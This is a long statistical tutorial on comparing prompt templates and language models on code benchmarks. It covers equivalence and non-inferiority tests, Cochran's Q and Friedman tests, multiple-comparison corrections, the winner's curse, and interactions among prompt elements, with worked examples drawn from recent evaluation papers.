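A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests, because it leaves 5% in each tail. The templates count as equivalent if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points. Here it runs from −0.3 to +8.8, so the evaluator has shown neither that the templates differ nor that they are equivalent.

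With 21 discordant problems out of 164, no result could have shown that the two templates were equal within 3 points, because even a perfect tie would have had a 90% interval of ±4.6 points. With the same share of discordant problems, a benchmark would need at least 385 problems for a tie to show equality within 3 points.

### How many problems equality takes

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of problems that an equivalence test needs when the true difference is zero:

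$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.84)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here m is the margin, and 1.645 is the threshold of a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the example, a margin of 3 points requires about 880 problems. Singh describes this as 80% power, but 80% is the chance of passing each one-sided test separately. Two equal templates fail one test 20% of the time and the other test another 20%, so they pass both only 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing both, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which changes 0.84 to 1.28 in the formula and raises the requirement to about 1,200 problems.

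That figure applies only if the templates are exactly equal. If B is really 1 point better, it takes about 2,000 problems to show that the difference is below 3 points.

On a benchmark of fixed size, the evaluator can instead calculate which margin is within reach. With 13% of problems discordant, the margin is slightly larger than the minimum detectable difference:

| Problems | Difference found 80% of the time | Margin within which truly equal templates pass 80% of the time |
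|---|---|---|
| 164 | 7.8 points | 8.2 points |
| 500 | 4.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |

The number of problems needed to show equality depends on how often the results disagree, not directly on how hard the problems are. Singh studied compressed models, which store numbers less precisely so that they cost less to run. In 1,707 comparisons, mostly of compressed models with their originals, the typical share of problems whose outcome changed was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the results disagreed on 4.8% of questions in the median comparison. On the easier MMLU, they disagreed on 14%, so showing equality takes almost three times as many questions.

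Two models with the same accuracy can still get different questions right. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons in which Singh found identical accuracies. In another experiment, two compressed versions of one model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. By Singh's formula, it would take 2,730 problems to show that the two versions are equal within 2 points.

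### Non-inferiority

Sometimes only one of the two tests matters. Someone who wants to replace an expensive template with a cheaper one doesn't mind if the cheaper one turns out better, so they only need to rule out that it is worse by more than the margin. This single test is called a non-inferiority test.

In the running example, B is non-inferior to A with a 3-point margin, because the 90% interval rules out B being more than 0.3 points worse. But B uses more tokens, so this doesn't justify switching to A. The interval doesn't show that A is non-inferior to B, since A might be 8.8 points worse.

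*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) shows how the test can help with a choice between models. Patodiya ran compressed coding models on a laptop, using 542 problems from HumanEval+ and a similar benchmark. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 366 problems, and a more heavily compressed one with 7 billion solved 363. The smaller model solved 48 problems that the larger one missed, and the larger one solved 45 that the smaller one missed. The smaller model's lead was 0.55 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to +3.5.

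With a 3-point margin, Patodiya could not call the two models equivalent, because the smaller one might be 3.5 points better. But the smaller model was non-inferior and the larger one used about twice as much energy per solved problem, so the uncertainty about equivalence did not matter for choosing between them.

Patodiya acknowledges choosing the margin after seeing the data. The non-inferiority result holds for any margin above 2.4 points. The conclusion about equivalence is more sensitive to the choice, because a margin of 3.6 points would have reversed it.

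### Who sets the margin

An evaluator can call almost any two templates equivalent by choosing a wide enough margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to check that the two versions are equally difficult. All 12 models it tests this way pass. For four of them, McNemar's test also finds a significant difference between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. These results are compatible because a large test can show both that a difference exists and that it is smaller than the margin.

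The margin of 10 points matches the tolerance that *NOLLI* sensibly allows in its difficulty levels. With that margin, templates A and B in the running example would count as "equivalent", although B might be almost 9 points better. Studies of prompting often report gains of a few points as improvements, and a researcher who does so can't treat differences of that size as negligible elsewhere.

Some authors set the margin by convention. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compares exam questions written by models with real ones and uses a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. It gives two reasons: smaller effects are commonly considered trivial, and half that margin would require impractically large samples. The first reason doesn't apply to pass rates. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard deviation of a single result is 40 percentage points, so the convention would treat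 any difference under 8 points as trivial. The second reason concerns what the evaluator can feasibly test, not what difference matters to people who use the result.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin better. The margin is 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is also about 0.2 standard deviations but is smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. The paper also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. For templates, the nearest equivalent to disagreement between raters is the effect of rewording a template without changing its technique. Patodiya instead compares the margin with a known improvement. Moving to the larger model at the same level of compression gained at least 5.2 points, which is more than the 3-point margin.

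The people who will bear the consequences of failures are best placed to set the margin. A team that sends 10,000 coding requests a month can translate 3 points into 300 more failed programs. It can then estimate the harm, which depends on whether its own tests or its customers catch the failures. A tool that changes a live system unsupervised may need a smaller margin than one that suggests code to a programmer.

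Researchers don't know these costs for every reader, so they can't choose one margin that suits everyone. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) addresses this by testing equivalence with a margin of 5 points, fixed in advance, and also reporting the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass. One setup passes at 5 points when compared with GPT-5.2, but needs 7 when compared with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore enough for a reader who can accept a loss of 7 points, but inconclusive for one who can accept only 5. For the running example, the smallest margin is 8.8 points.

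Authors rarely report that much. Singh audited 16 published claims, from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the individual results for the tasks on which the claim rested.

The number of problems needed to show equality grows with the inverse square of the margin. In the running example, it is about 1,200 for a margin of 3 points, 2,700 for 2 points and 11,000 for 1 point. Most code benchmarks have too few problems to show that two templates are within 1 point of each other, unless the templates disagree on very few problems.

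### Fixing the bounds and testing the test

Setting the margin in advance protects against choosing one that fits the result, but it doesn't show whether the measurement is sound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used both a margin and checks on the measurement to test whether various ways of making a model cheaper to run lower the quality of its answers, as rated by another model on a scale from 1 to 7. Before the main run, Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 rating points and wrote predictions for every condition into the analysis program.

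The study also included null tests, comparisons in which the true difference must be zero. In the first, the unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and the two sets of answers differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The second used a speed-up method that in theory leaves the distribution of the model's answers unchanged. A failure in the first test would have meant a fault in the rating or the analysis, and a failure in only the second, a fault in the software that generated the answers. During development, the second test exposed two faults in that software.

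An evaluator can do the first test by running template A twice and comparing the runs as if they came from different templates. About 5% of such comparisons should be significant. A single comparison can't establish that rate, but a large difference would suggest that something changed between the runs, such as the model version or the extractor.

Kaplan also included changes known to do harm, to check that the method could detect a loss. Two conditions that had lowered ratings by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work now lowered them by 1.07 and 1.67. The method detected both losses, which were larger than predicted.

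Over all 220 prompts, a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per number was equivalent to the original within 0.3 points. Within the five subject areas, which had 40 to 60 prompts each, it was equivalent in three and the result was undetermined in two. But Kaplan's conclusion calls it indistinguishable from the original at 0.3 points in every area. That wording doesn't separate the three areas where the test showed equivalence from the two where it only failed to find a difference.

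Equal performance in one area is also weak evidence of equal performance in others. A 3-bit version of a model was equivalent to the original on arithmetic problems, where the original always received the top rating, but lost 1.1 points on hard problems. Two templates may likewise be equal on an easy benchmark only because almost any prompt is good enough there.

Kaplan's later study of harmful training kept most of this design, including the null test. Two runs of the same model differed significantly on self-interest in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Kaplan fixed the main comparisons and analyses before each experiment, but not the reference bounds of 5 percentage points and 0.3 rating points. The study therefore reports the smallest range around zero that contains each 90% interval, so readers can apply their own margin.

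One of its results shows that a finding of equality may hold only under the settings tested. Among models that reasoned before answering, one trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same two models were 30 points apart. Similarly, showing that two templates are equal with one model and one set of settings doesn't show that they are equal with other models or settings.

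### The Bayesian counterpart

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the difference lies within the margin of −3 to +3 points, which Bayesian statisticians call the region of practical equivalence. If every size of difference was equally plausible beforehand, then in the running example there is a 32% probability that the templates are within 3 points of each other, a 68% probability that B is better by more than 3 points, and a less than 1% probability that A is. An evaluator might require 95% before calling the templates practically equivalent, so the result is still undecided.

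This avoids the awkward step of rejecting a hypothesis to show its opposite, but the result still depends on the margin and the starting assumption. If the evaluator instead expects differences to be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same data give an 83% probability that the templates are within 3 points of each other, and the best estimate of B's advantage falls from 4.3 points to 1.5.

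This second analysis corrects for exaggeration by shrinking large leads on small benchmarks towards zero. But with only 164 problems, the evaluator's prior beliefs affect the conclusion at least as much as the data do.

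## Comparing many templates and picking the best

Evaluators usually try more than two templates. Suppose the evaluator in this example also tried six others on the same 164 problems, and the eight totals were 138 (template B), 135, 134, 134, 133, 131 (template A), 130 and 129. B leads the worst template by nine problems, or 5.5 points. If those two disagree on 21 problems, as A and B do, the split is 15 to 6 in B's favor, and the chi-squared version of McNemar's test without continuity correction gives p = 0.0495.

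That counts as significant, but the evaluator had 28 pairs in which to find such a result. In general, k templates make k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The 27 templates that Jadhav and colleagues tested make 351 for each model, and the 32 possible combinations of five optional instructions make 496. If all the templates are equally good and each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the false alarms add up quickly:

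| Templates | Pairs | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 8 | 28 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 27 | 351 | 18 | 97% |
| 32 | 496 | 25 | 99% |

The last column assumes that each template's score has independent, normally distributed noise of the same size. The tests are still not independent under this assumption. If they were, comparing eight templates would produce at least one false alarm 76% of the time instead of 51%.

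The tests are not independent because they reuse the same scores. A template that happens to do well on these 164 problems looks good in all seven of its comparisons. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) notes that two comparisons with the same baseline have a correlation of one half even if the scores are unrelated, because both subtract the same baseline score. False alarms therefore come in clusters. With eight equally good templates, a study that has any false alarms has nearly three on average. If a study reports that B beat three other templates, all three wins may come from one lucky run, so they may not be three separate pieces of evidence.

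### One test for all the templates

Cochran's Q test asks whether the totals of several templates differ by more than chance would explain. It extends McNemar's test to any number of templates:

$$Q=\frac{k(k-1)\sum_j (C_j-\bar C)^2}{\sum_i R_i(k-R_i)}$$

C_j is the number of problems solved with template j, C̄ is the average of these totals, and R_i is the number of templates that solve problem i. The product R_i(k − R_i) counts the pairs of templates that disagree on problem i, so a problem solved by all or none of the templates adds zero to the sum. With two templates, the formula reduces to McNemar's statistic, (c − b)²/(b + c).

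The eight totals average 133, and their squared deviations add up to 60. If the 28 pairs of templates disagree on 21 problems on average, the denominator is 28 × 21 = 588, and Q is 8 × 7 × 60/588 = 5.7. The evaluator compares this with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom and gets p = 0.57. Eight equally good templates would have totals at least this far apart more than half the time.

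When scores aren't simply pass or fail, as when the evaluator averages five answers per problem, the Friedman test does the same job. It ranks the templates on each problem, and tied templates share the average of their ranks. If four templates solve a problem in 5, 3, 3 and 0 of five attempts, their ranks are 4, 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The test then asks whether the average ranks r̄_j over N problems are further apart than chance would explain:

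$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_j\left(\bar r_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

This version of the Friedman statistic is for data without ties. Code benchmarks produce many ties, which software handles by dividing the statistic by a correction factor. On pass/fail results, the corrected statistic equals Cochran's Q. Like Wilcoxon's test, the Friedman test ignores the size of a difference, so it doesn't test whether the average pass rates differ.

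A significant result from either test shows only that the templates are not all equal. If one of the eight breaks the extractor and scores near zero, Q will be very large. But if the other seven are equal, uncorrected pairwise tests among them will still produce at least one false positive over 40% of the time.

An overall test can also miss a single good template. If seven templates solve 132 problems each and one solves 143, Q gives p = 0.18. But if the good template solves 16 problems that one of the others misses, and misses 5 that the other solves, an exact test of that pair gives p = 0.027. An evaluator who cares about a particular comparison should test it directly, whether or not Q is significant.

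*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of test on 185 Python tasks. For seven models given the same prompt, Q was 121.7 with six degrees of freedom, so the models clearly differed. Exact McNemar tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, found significant differences in 12 of the 21 pairs.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method, which Siddeeq and colleagues used, is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest of m with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value that passes, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant.

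Suppose an evaluator compares four templates with one baseline and gets these p-values:

| p-value | Holm's threshold | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | keep | 0.0125 | keep |
| 0.02 | 0.0167 | stop | 0.025 | keep |
| 0.03 | – | – | 0.0375 | keep |
| 0.19 | – | – | 0.05 | reject |

Holm keeps only the first result, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three.

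Holm limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set, to 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the share of false alarms among the results it declares significant, averaged over many such studies. Its standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positively correlated ones. Comparisons among all pairs of templates don't strictly qualify, because a lucky score for B raises its lead over A and lowers C's lead over B.

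Benjamini–Hochberg suits exploratory work, such as screening 31 variations of a template for a few to test again, because a false positive there leads to one more run. Holm suits a confirmatory study, where readers may adopt any template that is significantly better under the correction and nobody plans to test it again.

With both methods, whether a template's result is significant depends on which other templates are tested. If the evaluator adds four templates with p-values over 0.5 to the table above, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps only the first result. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the run which tests to correct together. Comparing seven templates with a single baseline takes seven tests, while comparing all eight with each other takes 28.

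Corrections make small benchmarks even less sensitive. The exact test's minimum of six problems rises to nine when the p-value must pass the first threshold for 7 tests, eleven for 28 tests and fifteen for 496. Fifteen problems are 9.1 points on a 164-problem benchmark. With a Bonferroni threshold, the minimum detectable difference in the running example rises from 7.8 points to 9.9 for 7 tests, 11 for 28 and 13 for 496.

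Large effects survive Holm's correction. *Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports 258 significant results out of 288 after applying it. By contrast, Siddeeq and colleagues compared a standard prompt with a security-focused one on seven models, and every p-value was 1.000 after correction. Pass rates changed by at most 2.7 points. Holm multiplies the smallest of seven p-values by seven, so even that one must have been at least 0.14 before correction. None of the differences would therefore have been significant at the 0.05 level without the correction, though this doesn't show that the two prompts are equal.

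### Nine models and 36 comparisons

Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU results of nine models, applying Holm's correction across all 36 pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8).

By the normal approximation, these gaps had p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 before correction, so each would have been significant on its own. After correction, all three had a p-value of 0.065. Holm's method sorts results from the smallest p-value to the largest and doesn't let an adjusted p-value fall below the one before it, so a high value can carry over to later results.

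Holm would give the same results for the last three gaps if it corrected for only the eight neighbouring gaps, arguably the only ones that matter to a reader of the ranking, instead of all 36. It had already found the other 33 differences significant, so it multiplied the last three p-values by 3, 2 and 1, as it would have done with a set of eight. Benjamini–Hochberg would probably have found all 36 significant. Whether the three gaps count as significant therefore depends on whether the reader wants no false alarms in the ranking or can accept a few.

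In crowded rankings, correcting for multiple comparisons hardly matters because most gaps are too small to be significant anyway. Yang and Chen tested 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found only three significant gaps without correction.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Correcting the p-values helps an evaluator judge whether B is better, but it doesn't change B's pass rate of 84.1%. If the evaluator singled B out because it scored highest, that rate is probably too high, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually due partly to luck. Statisticians call this selection bias or the winner's curse.

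The standard error of B's lead over A is 2.8 points, the same as for two templates with independent noise of 2 points each, since √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. Suppose eight templates are equally good and the noise in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.424 on average, so the highest-scoring template will average 1.424 × 2 = 2.8 points above the mean. The lowest-scoring template will average the same distance below it, for a gap of 5.7 points. With 27 templates, the largest draw averages 2.0 and the gap is 8.0 points.

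The invented totals fit this pattern well. B is 3.0 points above the average of the eight templates and 5.5 above the worst. If A was the baseline from the start and B was the best of the other seven, B would lead A by 2.7 points on average even if all eight were equally good, compared with the 4.3 points the evaluator observed.

If the templates really differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. Let s be the standard deviation of the templates' true pass rates and e that of the noise. With normal distributions, the real share of an advantage over the average is

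$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

The more realistic guess for the effect of rewording is s = 1 point. With e = 2 points, the share is then one fifth, so the best of eight templates would appear to be 3.2 points above average but would really be 0.6 points above it.

This can bias a comparison of techniques when researchers try more wordings for one than for the other. If they try eight wordings of a request for a plan and one wording of a plain request, the best planning template will lead by 3.2 points on average, even if planning has no effect. A fair comparison uses the same number of wordings for each technique.

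*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) argues that the bias arises whenever researchers use the same labelled data to choose a prompt and to report its performance, even if the model never trains on that data.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias on tasks other than coding. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of items. They then scored the final instructions on 600 other items. Scores on the selection items were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In another experiment, the prompt optimizer GEPA used 16 mathematics problems for selection. Its estimated improvement was 6.2 points, but the new prompt was actually 0.9 points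 worse.

HumanEval's 164 problems are closer to the upper end of that range, but these loops also try dozens of candidates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, where the best prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference value. Some of that gap is a real difference in quality, because the reference weights every shortlisted prompt almost equally, and the best one may well be better than the average.

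Leaderboards have the same problem when a company submits many versions of a model and publishes only the best. In simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), privately testing 20 versions raised the best rating on Chatbot Arena by about 50 points. Messing calculates the inflation as above, by multiplying the expected maximum by the standard deviation of the noise.

### What the remedies cost

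The cleanest remedy is to choose the template on one set of problems and test it on another, but this loses precision on a small benchmark. Splitting 164 problems in half raises the standard error of a lead from 2.8 to 4.0 points, and the minimum detectable difference from 7.8 to 11. It also makes the choice of template less reliable, because each score has 2.8 points of noise instead of 2.

With seven comparisons against a baseline, a Bonferroni correction on all 164 problems is more sensitive than a split (it can detect a difference of 9.9 points, compared with 11 for the split). The two are about equally sensitive for comparing all pairs of eight templates, and the split is more sensitive for all pairs of 32. A split is also safer when the number of templates tried is unknown, as can happen with an automatic optimizer. Unlike a correction, it gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's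 pass rate.

Xu and colleagues found that choosing on one part of the questions and scoring on the rest, instead of reporting the best score on all of them, brought the reported score closer to their reference in mathematics but moved it further away in law. With the split, no question was used for both choosing and scoring, but fewer were left for the final score.

Fresh problems from elsewhere avoid this drawback, but measuring a small gain takes many of them. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each loop on 64 unused items. This removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. They calculate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. An evaluator could choose a template on one coding benchmark and confirm its gain on another, which requires only extra tokens.

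Rerunning the finalists on the same problems takes little compute and removes part of the winner's expected overstatement. If prediction noise contributes twice as much to the standard error as data noise, as assumed earlier, it accounts for four fifths of the variance and of the overstatement. The model generates new answers in the second run, so the overstatement for eight equally good templates falls from 2.8 points to about 0.6 in that run's scores. The rest arises because some templates happen to suit these particular problems, and removing it requires testing on other problems.

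If the templates cost the same and the evaluator knows nothing else about them, the one with the highest score is still the best guess. The evaluator should use it but expect it to do less well than its score. Hu and Tang found that stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not improve the final results. Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half left the prompts 1.6 points worse on average than taking the top scorer, though that difference could be due to chance.

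Naming the main comparison in advance does not reduce the test's sensitivity. If the evaluator wrote down "B against A" before the run, that test keeps its 5% threshold and all 164 problems, however the other six templates perform. But the evaluator has to choose one template before seeing any results. If a different template scores highest, its result is exploratory and needs a new test.

The evaluator should also report every template they tried, including early drafts that they ran on the benchmark and dropped, so that readers can make their own correction. A p-value of 0.004 against a baseline passes Bonferroni's threshold if the template was the best of 12, but not if it was the best of 13.

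Yang and Chen do a similar calculation for leaderboards, where the number of attempts is secret. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model's lead would remain statistically significant with at most 11 hidden variants under Bonferroni's correction, or 13 to 17 if the variants resemble one another as much as models do within the public families Yang and Chen measured. Meta is known to have tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before one release.

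## Apparent trends and interactions between prompt elements

An evaluator who tries several templates may notice a trend in their scores. Suppose the model in the running example solves 131 problems with template A, 135 with a template that asks for a two-line plan, and 138 with template B, which asks for a full plan. More planning seems to produce better code.

The scores of three templates can be ordered in six ways, and in two of those they rise or fall steadily. If the templates are equally good, a steady pattern will appear one time in three, ignoring ties. The chance is one in twelve with four templates and one in sixty with five. These chances halve if the evaluator predicted the direction.

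The 27 templates in Jadhav and colleagues' study vary three elements (output format, persona and urgency) at three levels each, and the paper gives the average pass rate at each level for four models. Three of the resulting twelve sequences of three averages rise or fall steadily, whereas chance alone would produce four on average. One of the three is urgency for GPT-4o-mini, where the pass rate rises from 76.6% to 78.7% and then 80.2%.

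A trend also requires levels whose order was set before the results were known, because any three different scores can be arranged to rise afterwards. The number of examples in a prompt has a natural order. Jadhav and colleagues describe the sequence from no format to JSON to XML as increasing in intensity, but XML isn't obviously a stronger constraint than JSON.

### Testing a trend

In the mixed-effects logistic model for repeated answers, x was 0 for template A and 1 for template B. A trend test across three templates instead codes x as 0, 1 and 2, or as the number of examples in each template. β is then a slope, the change in log-odds per unit of x, and a single test of β replaces the three pairwise tests.

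A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. In each round, the evaluator shuffles each problem's three results among the three templates and recalculates the slope over all the problems.

*The trends for the “trend toward significance” in the pediatric literature* (2022) lists the Cochran–Armitage test among the formal tests for trends. That test is meant for separate groups, so it would not account for all the templates being tested on the same problems.

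In the planning example, suppose that 31 problems pass with some of the three templates and fail with others. Shuffling then gives a p-value of about 0.15, close to the p-value from comparing A and B alone. With three equally spaced levels, the slope of a straight line fitted to the pass rates depends only on the first and last levels, so the middle template makes the pattern look more orderly without changing the slope.

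A slope also can't show scores that rise and then fall. GPT-4o averaged 80.8% with no urgency, 86.2% with moderate urgency and 83.5% with extreme urgency. An evaluator who expects a peak has to add a curved term, such as a quadratic, to the statistical model before seeing the results.

### Significant for one model but not for another

Suppose that B beats A by 7 points on one model and by 3 points on another, each with a standard error of 2.8 points. The first lead is significant (p = 0.01) and the second isn't (p = 0.28), but this doesn't show that planning helps the first model more. The difference between the two leads is 4 points, with a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²) = 4.0, so its p-value is 0.31.

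The statistician Andrew Gelman described this mistake, with a similar example, in the blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005). A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), points out that even p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from two separate experiments of the same size, the difference between the results is about 1.1 times its own standard error.

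The mistake is common in other fields. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (2021) looked at studies of whether a treatment affects males and females differently. Researchers had tested the difference between the two effects only 29% of the time. When they hadn't, they most often noted that the p-value was below 0.05 for one sex and not for the other.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends comparing two effects in a single test. To test whether the effect of switching from template A to template B differs between two models, the evaluator can calculate B's result minus A's on each problem for each model, subtract the second model's difference from the first's, and test whether the average is zero.

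Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. Two prompt elements interact if the effect of adding one depends on whether the other is present:

$$\text{interaction}=(\text{both}-\text{first only})-(\text{second only}-\text{neither})$$

An estimate of the interaction between two prompt elements combines four noisy scores instead of two, so its standard error is about √2 times that of a simple difference. The evaluator therefore needs twice as many problems for the same precision.

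In a regression, an interaction is the product of two variables. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how people and models interpret "if" sentences, fits a logistic mixed-effects model with and without the product of prompt type and sentence type. Including the product improved the fit far more than expected by chance (χ² = 33.7 with one degree of freedom), which supports the claim that the prompt's effect depends on the sentence type.

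### Three prompt elements in 27 combinations

Jadhav and colleagues asked whether separate tests of prompt elements can predict how a combination will perform. They tested all 27 combinations of three elements: output format (free, JSON or XML), persona (none, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience), and urgency text (none, a moderate request for thoroughness, or a message about a production outage that put the developer's job at risk). Five OpenAI models each answered the 164 HumanEval+ problems once per template, at temperature 0 except for o3-mini, which ran at 1.

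For each of the eight templates with all three elements active, Jadhav and colleagues added the separate effects of the elements to the score of the baseline, the template with none of them. They call the gap between this prediction and the actual score the three-way interaction. For GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency, the published figures imply this sum:

$$73.8+5.5-2.4+8.5=85.4$$

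The model actually scored 73.2%, so the interaction is −12.2 points, the largest in the study.

| Model | Baseline | Range over 27 templates | Average interaction | Interactions below −2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1–84.8% | −7.6 points | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0–87.8% | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5–90.2% | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8–90.9% | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |
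| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8–91.5% | – | – |

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that combining constraints degrades the GPT-4o models' performance by more than the sum of the constraints' separate effects, while the GPT-4.1 models are resistant to this. They left o3-mini out of this analysis because the individual constraints had such large effects on it.

Statistics textbooks define a three-way interaction as what remains after accounting for the interactions between each pair of elements. Jadhav and colleagues' figure includes the pairwise interactions, so it can't show whether a combination fails because of all three elements or only two.

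### How uncertain the interactions are

The paper gives no standard errors for the interactions, so the estimates here are independent calculations from its published figures. Each separate effect is a score minus the baseline, so the interaction can be rewritten as

$$I=Y_{\text{all three}}-Y_{\text{format}}-Y_{\text{persona}}-Y_{\text{urgency}}+2\,Y_{\text{baseline}}$$

The same baseline score counts twice in each of the eight interactions. If GPT-4o-mini's baseline score was low by chance, all eight are too low. Six more baseline successes out of 164 would raise every interaction by 7.3 points and bring the average from −7.6 to nearly zero.

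For two pairs of GPT-4o-mini's templates, the paper gives enough detail to work out the number of discordant problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points for each pair. If the results of any two templates are equally correlated, each score contributes 3.1/√2 = 2.2 points of separate noise. The squares of the five weights in the formula add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8, so one interaction has a standard error of 2.2 × √8 = 6.2 points, twice that of a simple difference. The study would have 80% power only for interactions of about 17 points or more.

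Averaging the eight interactions lowers the standard error only to about 5 points, because they share the baseline and draw on the same six single-element scores. An average of −7.6 points is 1.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.14).

All eight interaction estimates are negative, but this is weak evidence of interactions because the estimates share so many scores. If there were no interactions, all eight would be negative roughly one time in six, compared with one time in 256 if the estimates were independent.

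"Degradation" also describes the results poorly, because here it means scoring below the additive predictions, not below the baseline. GPT-4o-mini's eight three-element templates averaged 78.4%, 4.6 points above its baseline, and included the best of all 27 templates. The worst of the eight solved 120 problems, one fewer than the baseline's 121. GPT-4o's three-element templates averaged 84.6%, against a baseline of 79.3%, and one of them tied for its best score. The additive predictions for GPT-4o go up to 94.5%, but none of its 27 templates scored above 87.8%.

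Jadhav and colleagues suggest that JSON combines worse with other elements than XML does, perhaps because the model has to handle escape characters and brackets. The interactions for GPT-4o-mini fit this, averaging −10.7 points with JSON and −4.6 with XML. But the interactions for GPT-4o show the opposite, averaging −1.1 points with JSON and −7.3 with XML.

### The selected pairs

Jadhav and colleagues also applied McNemar's test to a few pairs of templates. The paper prints the formula for the plain chi-squared version, but its p-values match the exact test. The odds ratios and pass rates imply these splits of the discordant problems:

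| Model | Higher-scoring template | Lower-scoring template | Split | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Extreme urgency only (82.9%) | JSON, expert, moderate urgency (73.2%) | 22 to 6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | JSON only (79.3%) | JSON, expert, moderate urgency (73.2%) | 18 to 8 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o | Moderate urgency only (87.8%) | JSON, generic persona (75.0%) | 25 to 4 | below 0.001 |

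The first comparison sets the best of six single-element templates against the worst of eight three-element templates. The observed gap is 9.8 points, but it would average about 6 even if all 14 templates were equally good. A Bonferroni correction for the 48 possible pairs raises the p-value to about 0.18. The correction is conservative because the pairs share templates, so the evidence is perhaps borderline. The comparison also replaces extreme urgency with moderate urgency, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding constraints.

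The second comparison does isolate it, because both templates ask for JSON. Jadhav and colleagues call its p-value of 0.076 "a marginally significant trend". The plain chi-squared formula in their paper would have given 0.0499 for the same split, which is barely significant.

Describing a single p-value as a trend is misleading. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* (2025) notes that a trend implies several results pointing the same way. The word also suggests that more data would have produced significance. In *Trap of trends to statistical significance*, Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014) calculated how p-values would change with more data, assuming no prior preference for any effect size. Starting from p = 0.08, doubling the data makes the p-value larger 23% of the time, and adding 20% more data leaves the result non-significant more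 than half the time.

The third comparison, between the best and worst of GPT-4o's 27 templates, has the strongest statistical support. Its exact p-value of 0.0001 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 351 pairs. This shows that GPT-4o's templates differ in performance, but not that three elements interfere with each other, since the worst template contains only two.

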